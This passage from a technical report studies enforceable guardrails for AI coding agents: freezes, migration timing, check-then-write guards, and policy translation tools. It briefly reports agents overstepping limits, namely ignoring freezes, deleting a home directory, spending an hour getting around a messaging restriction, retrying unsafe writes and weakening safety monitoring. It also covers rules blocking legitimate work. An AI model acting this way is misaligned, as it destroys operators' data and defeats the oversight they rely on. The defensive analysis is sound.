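| Deploy freeze | Deployment jobs that check the variable | Other jobs and anything done outside GitLab |
| Sync window | Syncs of the matching applications | Changes made directly on the cluster |
| Database structure lock | Merging a change to the structure file | The same change made directly on the database |

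None of them would stop an agent from sending a command directly to the production database. To prevent that, Fernhill would have to withdraw write permission from the agents' and engineers' database accounts at 18:00. Enforcing "No changes to production" therefore requires several mechanisms, all set to the same dates.

### A migration that starts at 17:50

On 20 December, ten minutes before Fernhill's freeze, Tom's agent asks to start a database migration, a change to the structure of the tables. The migration takes twenty minutes and changes how the shop stores delivery notes. It adds a new column to the orders table at 17:50, copies the old notes into it in batches until 18:07, switches the website to the new column, and deletes the old column at 18:10.

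| When the engine checks the time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The engine allows the migration at 17:50 | The migration finishes, but its last ten minutes fall inside the freeze |
| At each step | The engine refuses the first batch after 18:00 | Just over half the notes are in the new column |
| At the final commit | The database cancels everything at 18:10 | The tables are as they were at 17:49 |

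Checking only at the start allows the riskiest steps, switching the website and deleting the old column, to happen during the freeze. Checking before each step obeys the freeze strictly but leaves the migration half done. Customers would not notice here, because the website still uses the old column. If the agent had deleted that column first, the shop would be stuck, because the freeze forbids both finishing the migration and undoing it.

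A check at the final commit avoids a half-finished state if the whole migration is one transaction, which the database either completes or cancels. Sistla and colleagues describe Tether, which does something similar for files. But a transaction cannot include the deployment that switches the website. In PostgreSQL, a common database, adding the column also locks the orders table until the transaction ends, so customers could not order for twenty minutes. The check also has to use PostgreSQL's `clock_timestamp()` instead of `now()`, which returns the time at which the transaction began and would still return 17:50 at 18:10.

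It would be better not to start. If an action made at time t should take a time d, the engine can refuse it whenever the two periods would overlap:

t < end and t + d > start

For the migration, t + d is 18:10, which is after 18:00, so the engine refuses it. The latest permissible start is 17:40, or 17:20 if Fernhill doubles the estimate to be safe. AWS's *get-calendar-state* returns the time when a calendar will next open or close, which the engine needs.

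Estimates can still be wrong, so the freeze should also specify what happens to work in progress. Argo CD blocks a sync that began before a deny window unless the window has the `syncOverrun` setting, which lets the sync finish. If several deny windows are active, all of them must have the setting. Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs, lets customers request a freeze on maintenance, but the freeze does not cancel maintenance already on the schedule, according to its *Request a change freeze*. Fernhill could let a migration continue to its next safe stopping point if whoever writes the migration marks those points.

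### The gap between check and action

The facts can change between a check and an action, even if the check comes immediately before the action. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. One defence is a commit guard, which makes the check part of the write itself. The guard then needs a rule for which changes matter.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests several guards on sixteen infrastructure operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. In one operation, an agent reads that a snapshot has passed validation and asks to promote it to general use, but another program changes the snapshot's record before the write. In the dangerous version, the record now shows that the snapshot has failed validation, while in the harmless version only an audit counter has changed. Both changes give the record a new version number.

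The main test used a PostgreSQL database. A script proposed the correct action, and the other program made its change exactly in the gap. Each guard was tested in 3,520 runs, 1,600 of which contained a harmless change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, all runs | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check the conditions, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
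| Block if anything has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Check the conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, because the guard blocks every harmless change that alters the version and allows the rest. In a second test, with sixteen programs writing at random moments, the guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the updates were harmless and 45.5% when seven tenths were. A company can therefore expect such a guard to block many changes needlessly where harmless updates are common.

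In the second test, with random timing, a separate check just before the write let unsafe writes through in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between check and write lasted less than a millisecond. Without any check after the agent's 0.3 seconds of "thinking", up to 66.0% of writes were unsafe. Most of the risk came from the delay between when the agent read and when it acted, and real agents often take far longer than 0.3 seconds.

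A guard that checks conditions works only for conditions that somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that were not on the list, including an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the guard let all five through every time. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five. They caught the expired approval because the experiment marked the expiry by changing a field in the record. The start of a planned freeze changes no record, so a guard that looks for changed data would miss it, and only one that reads a clock would catch it.

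An emergency freeze is different because somebody declares it by changing a record, perhaps while a deployment is under way. Zheng and colleagues tested a comparable case, in which one program began to use a file while another was deleting it. When the two overlapped, all 100 deletions went through, even though the deletion command checked whether the file was in use. No deletions went through when both programs had to take the same lock first. The lock increased the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. For a freeze, this would mean that declaring it and deploying must both take the same lock first.

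A related error occurs when the permission check and the write are in separate systems. In the main test, 9.1% of runs with this arrangement ended in an unsafe write because somebody withdrew permission after the check. One of the eleven scripted situations makes up the same share of runs, so the arrangement probably failed every time that situation arose. For a planned freeze, a gap of a few milliseconds hardly matters. A longer gap would matter more, for example if the engine issued an approval at 17:59 that remained valid for an hour.

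In the same study, Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small models. A guard that used the version number written by the model allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases, while a guard that used the number recorded by the surrounding software allowed none. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number matched the new version.

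After a refusal, the models tried the unsafe write again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. They tried again in 1.6% of cases when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. These were small models, and the guard would have stopped the retries anyway, but a clear reason for each refusal should save Fernhill some pointless requests.

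Some systems postpone an action instead of refusing it. Turbot's *Guardrails Change Window* describes a tool that queues its own automatic corrections until the next permitted period. Queuing suits corrections that the tool can recalculate. If Fernhill queued the deletion of Tom's volume on 21 December, the command would run on 2 January based on information twelve days old, and production might be using the volume by then. The engine should therefore evaluate the request again before running the command, as it does after an approval.

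### Rules about order

Some limits depend on an earlier event instead of a date. Suppose Joan decides that nobody may deploy until the backup has finished. In the notation that Li and colleagues use for VIGIL, the rule is:

□(deploy ⇒ ◇⁻ backupFinished)

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". A monitor needs to store only one flag to enforce this. It sets the flag to "no" at the start, changes it to "yes" when it records that the backup has finished, and refuses any deployment while the flag is "no".

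The formula is weaker than Joan intended. A backup from last March or a backup of staging would satisfy it. The rule has to name the database and set a maximum age for the backup, such as one hour. VIGIL can connect steps through the object they share, so a check on one file does not count for another.

The monitor also needs the time the backup finished. A cloud provider usually accepts a backup request at once and completes the work later, so a successful tool call shows only that the backup has started. VIGIL builds its history from the agent's tool calls, so a nightly backup made by another program would not appear there. Fernhill could instead have the engine query the provider for the time of the last completed backup and treat that time as an attribute of the database. Even an engine without memory, such as Cedar, can then evaluate the rule as an ordinary condition.

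A rule that requires a later action, such as "after every deployment, run the health check", has the same problem as the rule about deleting temporary volumes. VIGIL checks such rules when the run ends, and by then a faulty deployment may have been live for an hour. Fernhill could instead block the next deployment until the health check for the previous one has passed.

### What researchers have measured

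There is little evidence on whether agents obey an unenforced freeze. UnderSpecBench does not yet test unclear timing, which Ji and colleagues left to future versions. Zheng and colleagues tested guards on data but did not include a calendar or freeze. The documentation from AWS, GitLab and Argo CD explains how their freezes work but gives no figures for how many changes they stop or how many of those changes were harmless. The Replit deletion shows that an agent can ignore a freeze, and the studies of banned contributions suggest that agents comply with a direct request despite a ban, but neither shows how often agents ignore freezes.

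A useful experiment would vary more than whether the agent can read the dates. An agent may violate a freeze because it doesn't know the current time, converts the time zone wrongly, or doesn't realise that a twenty-minute job will run into the freeze. These failures differ from reading the rule and disregarding it, and most can be remedied by giving the agent the time and the calendar's state.

### Emergency exceptions

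On 24 December, Fernhill's checkout stops working, and the repair requires a change to production. If the freeze has no exceptions, engineers can make the repair only by switching off the check that enforces it. That removes the limit for every agent and every system until somebody remembers to switch the check back on. Engineers who have done this once during an outage will know how to do it again for something less urgent.

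During a hard freeze, GitLab allows changes needed to resolve a serious incident if both the engineer on call and the incident manager approve. The incident manager must then inform senior management. For any other change, the requester must open an issue with a justification and an estimate of the revenue affected, and a vice-president or a delegate must approve it in a comment.

The software is less strict than the handbook. GitLab's *Production Change Lock*, which documents the company's internal deployment platform, describes a variable named `CHANGE_LOCK_OVERRIDE` that lets a deployment through during a freeze. According to the page, setting the variable does not count as permission, which must come from a senior director or a delegate. The page does not mention an expiry. An agent that finds the variable while trying to finish a deployment may not understand, as an engineer might, that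 being able to override a freeze is different from being allowed to.

Fernhill could make the permission itself the thing that opens the freeze:

```yaml
exceptions:
  - rule: year-end-freeze
    subject: agent working for tom.hale
    action: deploy
    object: production/checkout
    reason: customers cannot pay
    granted_by: joan.pereira
    expires: 2026-12-24 16:30 UTC
```

This exception has to be part of the freeze's condition. A separate rule allowing the deployment would have no effect, because the freeze's denial would override it. The agent must not be able to write to the file, and the engine should accept an entry only from Joan or from a deputy who can act while she is asleep. The entry covers only one system, so Tom's agent cannot use it to delete a volume, and it expires, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. The freeze applies again at 16:30, but work in progress needs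 the same rule about stopping points as the migration did.

The log should record the exception and every action taken under it, so that Joan can check after the holidays whether the agent changed only the checkout. She should also count the exceptions. If Fernhill grants several a day, the freeze probably covers too much, and people will soon approve requests with as little thought as they give to other prompts. A narrower freeze, like GitLab's lock on database structure, would need fewer exceptions, and people would be more likely to read each request carefully.

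## Writing the rules and keeping them correct

Fernhill's specification now includes a freeze with exceptions, a deletion rule, several labels and a list of what uses each volume. Somebody had to turn this common knowledge into a form that software can check, and somebody has to update it when the shop's systems change. Most teams would start from the sentences they have already written for their agents.

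### What people write and what software can enforce

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many such sentences Claude Code could enforce as written. The study took 481 public CLAUDE.md files from GitHub and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules, then judged whether Claude Code has a built-in control, such as a permission rule or sandbox setting, that can apply each rule without extra code.

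The model found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Two security practitioners separately labelled a sample of 180 lines and sentences. On their strict standard, under which the control has to cover the whole rule, only 4.4% had a match. Most of the difference comes from controls that can block the right command but cannot take account of the rest of the rule. Yan describes four kinds of mismatch:

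- The rule has a condition that a command pattern cannot express. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" is an example, because a permission rule cannot tell whether a release is under way.
- The rule concerns content, as in "never commit secrets". Permission rules match commands and file paths, not what is in a file.
- The rule depends on meaning or on the state of a system. One file allows the backend to read a certain field but never to write to it.
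- The rule concerns where data may go, as in "only LLM API calls leave the network".

The message "no changes over Christmas" would fail for the first reason, since none of the controls that Yan lists takes a date.

A rule without a match may still be enforced through a cloud permission or an automated test, neither of which the study examined. Yan also excluded hooks, which are programs that Claude Code can run before a tool call, because a developer has to write the code for them. The language model estimated that added code could check about half of the 870 rules, but nobody verified that estimate. The search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Companies with live databases may write different rules.

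A developer reading a CLAUDE.md file cannot tell which rules a control enforces. "Do not run rails credentials" could become a deny rule, but "Never commit secrets or tokens", in the same file, could not. Yan proposes that harnesses mark each rule as enforced or advisory, so that developers know whether they still need to add a check.

### From a sentence to a rule

One of Yan's examples, "ask before deleting production data", is close to Fernhill's deletion rule. If Joan Pereira finds this sentence in the shop's CLAUDE.md and wants a policy engine to apply it, she first has to settle several questions that the wording leaves open.

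| Part of the sentence | Open question | Joan's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "ask" | Whom, and what if nobody answers? | Joan or her deputy, with a refusal after an hour |
| "before" | Does one approval cover one deletion or several, and for how long? | The deletions listed in the request, for 30 minutes |
| "deleting" | Does emptying a table or shortening backup retention count? | Both count |
| "production" | How does the engine recognise it? | Anything that staging does not use alone |
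| "data" | Do backups count? | Yes |
| Not stated | Who has to obey? | Agents and engineers, but not the website's own account |

Her answers turn five words into nine lines:

```yaml
- id: production-data-deletion
  source: "ask before deleting production data"
  subject: agents and engineers
  action: [delete, empty, shorten-backup-retention]
  object: any database, volume or backup
  unless: only staging uses the object
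  decision: ask joan.pereira or her deputy
  approval: covers the listed deletions for 30 minutes
  no_answer: deny after 60 minutes
```

Some of these choices have large effects. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent on tau2-bench's airline tasks, where the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If every change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, 36.8% of the changes in the same conversations broke it. Engineers who accept the same policy wording could therefore disagree about nearly half of the violations counted under the stricter reading.

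Joan can find such disagreements early by writing down example requests and the answers she expects. The examples should include requests that ought to succeed, such as the website's request to delete abandoned shopping baskets. She can later use the examples to test the finished rule.

### Automatic translation

A language model can draft the rules, but it may omit constraints. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which model-generated rules for AgentSpec missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. Several newer tools check the model's output before anyone uses it.

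*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns instruction files into checks on an agent's commands and code. *Prose2Policy* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates sentences about access into Rego, and *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) produces Cedar policies. NOMOS turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) generates Python code and proves properties of it.

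| Tool | How the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCov | People reviewed 384 of the violations that its checks had reported | 82.8% were real violations |
| Prose2Policy | Generated tests for 371 policies | 82.2% passed the tests of what to allow, and 98.9% passed the tests of what to refuse |
| AutoCedar | Comparison with the correct policy in 200 cases | 178 allowed exactly the right requests, compared with 132 for the same model without AutoCedar |
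| NOMOS | Separate, handwritten rules applied to the agent's changes | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes for the airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop |
| VeriGuard | Allow-or-deny decisions in two benchmarks | 100% correct in one and 95.1–97.2% in the other |

These results measure different things. Joan wants to know whether a rule allows exactly what it should, and only AutoCedar's test answers that directly.

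ContextCov's 82.8% measures false alarms but not missed violations. The tool produced 788 checks for 12 software projects. It tracks headings, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. It interprets ambiguous instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere. Sharma accepts the resulting false alarms because they push developers to write more precisely. That seems reasonable for a choice of package manager, but an overly strict interpretation could also block an urgent repair. ContextCov's improvement in compliance should be treated with some caution, because Sharma measured it with the same checks that had given the agent feedback. A language model also wrote the instruction files from the projects' documentation, so they may have been clearer than most.

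Prose2Policy derives the policy and its tests from the same extracted parts of the sentence, so if it misreads "nurses" as "staff", both will contain the mistake and the test will pass. The 98.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because the policies refuse by default and a policy that refused everything would score 100%. Of the 485 original statements, the tool rejected 96 as ambiguous and failed to produce working code for 18. Only 63% of the 485 led to a policy that passed the test of what to allow. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failed tests to the test generator, which has trouble with conditions based on time, and a freeze is one such condition.

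*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) observes that developers of policy-extraction tools usually check only a rule's form, if they check it at all. It proposes checking whether each rule means the same as its source sentence.

Yu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. A language model translated the airline's policy and the shop's policy five times each. All of the candidate rules named real tools, but 29 of 79 for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop had structural defects that kept them from working properly. One required the shop's agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that perform authentication. Another required the airline's agent to get the customer's confirmation before looking up a flight. A larger model made two of the same kinds of mistake.

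NOMOS finds these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, without using a language model. It cannot catch rules that run correctly but have the wrong meaning. For example, a telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

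Fernhill could similarly run a draft rule over last month's log and show Joan every request whose answer would change. But a quiet month would contain few emergencies, and replaying harmless requests cannot reveal a missing rule. In the shop test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. A reviewer who reads only the finished rules could easily miss such a gap, so Joan should check that each of the original sentences has a rule.

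### What a proof covers

A test checks a rule on particular requests, while a formal proof can cover every request that the policy's vocabulary can describe. AutoCedar first breaks the requirements into small conditions, which a reviewer approves one at a time. It uses these conditions to calculate two boundaries. The floor L contains every request that the policy must allow, and the ceiling U contains every request that it may allow. If P is the set of requests that the finished policy allows, a solver checks that:

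L ⊆ P ⊆ U

For Fernhill's deletion rule, the floor would include production deletions that Joan has approved, and the ceiling would exclude any she has not approved. If a draft policy fails, the solver returns a counterexample, such as a backup that Tom Hale's agent could delete without approval. The language model then revises the policy.

In the 200-case test, AutoCedar completed 197 policies, and all of them passed this check. But 19 differed from the correct policy because the boundaries were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denied. The solver could not detect these errors because it compared the policies only with the faulty boundaries. Real documents may cause more of these errors because they are usually less explicit than the test requirements, which a language model wrote from structured specifications. Vatsa and colleagues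 have not yet tested the process with human reviewers.

The vocabulary can also be wrong. Vatsa and colleagues describe a music app that is meant to let members of a band download that band's tracks. If the app records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download the tracks. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can reveal the mistake.

VeriGuard proves a statement about code, which computer scientists write as:

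{C_pre} p {C_post}

VeriGuard's proof shows that if the conditions C_pre hold before program p runs, the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. A language model writes both the program and the conditions, so, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge, the proof is only as reliable as a person's check of the conditions. When the agent is running, another model call extracts values such as an email's recipients from its text, and the proof does not cover that step. This may help explain why VeriGuard still made some wrong decisions in one benchmark. A separate test against attacks does not show how much the proof helped, because the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before the researchers added the proof stage.

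Like FORGE's guarantee, a proof about Fernhill's policy would depend on the engine intercepting every deletion and receiving accurate facts. If the photo volume had the wrong tag, then even with a valid proof, an agent could delete the volume without Joan's approval.

### When the system changes

A correct rule can become wrong without anyone editing it, for example if Fernhill adds a database, replaces a tool or loses the person who approves requests. As with missing data labels, the result of such a change depends partly on what the engine does when no rule matches.

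A mismatched input name can disable a rule. In some of Yu and colleagues' tests, a rule checked an input called `recipient`, but the email tool's input was called `recipients`. Rules with such mismatches never refused anything. In tests with a simulated Slack workspace, 15 of 105 attacks got through these rules, and none did after a repair. NOMOS compares the names when it creates the rules but not when it loads them later. If a supplier renamed an input in an update, a rule that checks it could stop working without an error message.

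ContextCov regenerates a check when the text or heading of its source instruction changes. This saves work on long instruction files, but moving the orders table to another server doesn't change the instruction, so the check isn't regenerated. Keeping the specification in the same repository as the code helps engineers update both together, but it doesn't help when someone creates a database by hand in the provider's dashboard.

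Fernhill therefore needs to compare the specification with the live systems regularly. A nightly program could list databases that no rule covers, rules that refer to missing resources, and approvers who have left the company. For each rule, it could also send a harmless request that the rule should block. A rule that has not matched anything for months might be broken or might cover a rare event, so a person should review it before anyone deletes it.

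The model can change too. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed people who build software-engineering agents. Some said a provider's update had changed their agent's behaviour when the team had changed nothing. Fernhill would have to retest its advisory rules after each update, because their effect depends on the model. An enforced rule gives the same result for the same request, whichever model sends it, though a new model may send different requests.

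### Rules that contradict each other

If a denial always overrides an approval, the engine can reach a decision, but nobody learns that the rules conflict. AutoCedar looks for conflicts before it writes the policy. If no request can satisfy all the conditions for some permitted action, AutoCedar removes conditions one at a time until it has the smallest group that still conflicts. A person can then decide which requirement is wrong.

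Other rules make sense individually but together leave the agent with no way to proceed. Suppose one of Fernhill's rules forbids deleting an old backup until a newer one exists, and another forbids starting a backup when the disk is nearly full. Once the disk reaches that point, the agent can neither make a new backup nor delete an old one. Yu and colleagues found that NOMOS can accept a pair of rules like this because it checks each rule for deadlock separately. Joan should therefore test the complete specification, including what happens when a disk is full or a service is down.

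### One rule in several formats

Fernhill needs the deletion rule at several enforcement points, and each has its own format.

| Enforcement point | Format | What happens to "ask Joan" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission rules | The prompt goes to whoever is running the session |
| AWS account | Access policy in JSON | The policy can only allow or deny |
| AWS gateway for agents | Cedar | The policy can only permit or forbid, so Joan's approval must be one of the facts in the request |
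| Check on Terraform plans | Rego | The answer can include Joan's name, but another program has to contact her |

Copying the rule by hand would create four versions that can become inconsistent over time. They would differ even at the start, because some formats have no way to specify an approver.

AGENTS.md is the closest thing to a common format for coding agents. According to its website, which Sharma cites, more than 60,000 public repositories contain such instruction files. The text has no formal meaning, which makes it easy for different harnesses to share but also leaves its rules advisory.

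Older standards do define formal meanings. XACML is a general language for access rules, and NIST's Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) represents them as a graph. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy note that most recent research on translation has used one of these two. They chose Rego instead because non-technical users can read its syntax and check the output, and because it already works with widely used infrastructure tools. They plan to add support for Cedar, XACML and NGAC.

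Even with a common format, Fernhill would have to define "production" for the software. In NOMOS, a person first prepares a fixed list of conditions, each with a program that evaluates it, and the language model can only choose from that list. The tests with customer-service policies needed 34 conditions. A standard could perhaps define general actions such as "delete", but each company would still have to describe its own systems.

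Fernhill could write each rule once and use an ordinary program to generate the other versions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* uses this design for NGAC. A language model fills in a small template, and a compiler with fixed rules converts it. Fernhill's compiler should stop with an error when a format cannot express part of a rule. If it dropped Joan's name without an error, for instance, Tom could approve a deletion by his own agent.

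### Why teams leave safeguards out

Even a well-written rule has no effect unless someone turns it on. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations and surveyed another 80. Some interviewees' teams knew the risks but were reluctant to add safeguards that might make their agents less effective. One interviewee said, "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

The interviewees also described two resulting incidents. In one, an agent in production worked for nearly an hour before getting around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In the other, thousands of sub-agents lost their instructions when they ran out of context and deleted a user's home directory.

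In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the prompt, for instance by intercepting tool calls, restricting access or requiring a person's authorisation. Only two of the twelve practices scored higher: writing recurring knowledge down as reusable instructions (83.8%) and having agents stop and ask when they lack information (83.5%). These ratings are opinions, and the study did not measure whether the practices prevented accidents. Most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies and built agents, so people who run production databases might answer differently.

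The fear of losing performance has some basis. Yu and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed with and without NOMOS when nobody was attacking them. With NOMOS, completion fell from 75.0% to 70.0% in a travel test and from 90.5% to 14.3% in a Slack test. The rules often blocked actions involving a person, channel or address that the user had not named. Many Slack tasks require the agent to find these by reading messages, so the rules stopped legitimate work.

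Engineers notice every needless refusal but rarely see the accidents a rule prevents, so they may be tempted to switch it off. Fernhill could reduce this temptation by first running the rule in a mode that only records what it would have refused. Joan could then narrow the rule before it interrupts anyone. Such a trial is unsuitable for rules that block irreversible deletions, because a single mistake during it could do more harm than months of false refusals.

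Sometimes there is no existing rule to enable. According to Lyu and colleagues, much of the knowledge that agents need exists only in developers' heads. An engineer can ask a colleague why a system works the way it does, but an agent can retrieve only what somebody has recorded. So Joan could start by recording answers to the questions that new engineers ask her most often.

### Who may change the specification

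If an agent can edit the rules that limit it, those rules are only advisory, even if a policy engine enforces them. An agent can make such a change without receiving a hostile instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Fernhill therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognise which instructions permit a change to its limits. The agent's account should not have write access to the specification, the policy engine or the log, though it can be allowed to read the rules.

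Ordinary code review is not enough to protect the rules if the agent uses an engineer's credentials. The agent could propose a change to the rules and approve it, and the history would show only the engineer's name. A different person should approve each change, using a credential that no agent can reach, such as a physical security key.

An organisation can use Claude Code's managed settings, which users cannot override, to prevent an engineer from relaxing the rules on one laptop, whether on purpose or because an agent suggested it. But a central security team may not know which volumes production uses, and could write rules so broad that engineers look for ways around them. At Fernhill, the security team could own the policy engine and the managed settings while Joan owns the rules for the databases.

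Changes that loosen a rule need more scrutiny than changes that tighten it. According to Yu and colleagues, the latest version of Progent uses a solver to determine whether an update narrows or expands what an agent may do. Fernhill could let any engineer tighten a rule immediately, which would help during an incident, but require Joan's approval to loosen one. Joan should still hear about tightened rules, because one could block the next repair.

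The facts the rules use need the same protection. If an agent can change a volume's tag from "production" to "staging", it can avoid the deletion rule without changing the specification. The same applies to the list of approvers, the data labels and the records of past approvals. Agents may have good reasons to tag the resources they create, so Fernhill could let them add tags to new staging resources but not change the tags on existing ones.

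Sharma suggests that an agent blocked by a badly scoped rule could propose a correction to the instruction file. Agents run into the rules more often than anyone else, so their proposals could reveal mistakes. But because each proposal would come from an agent whose task the rule had just blocked, the reviewer should see the blocked request, the original sentence and a list of other requests that the change would allow.

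The version history should record the reason for each change as well as its author and approver. AutoCedar links each rule to the sentence it came from. If Fernhill did the same, Joan could revise one sentence and review only the rules that depend on it.
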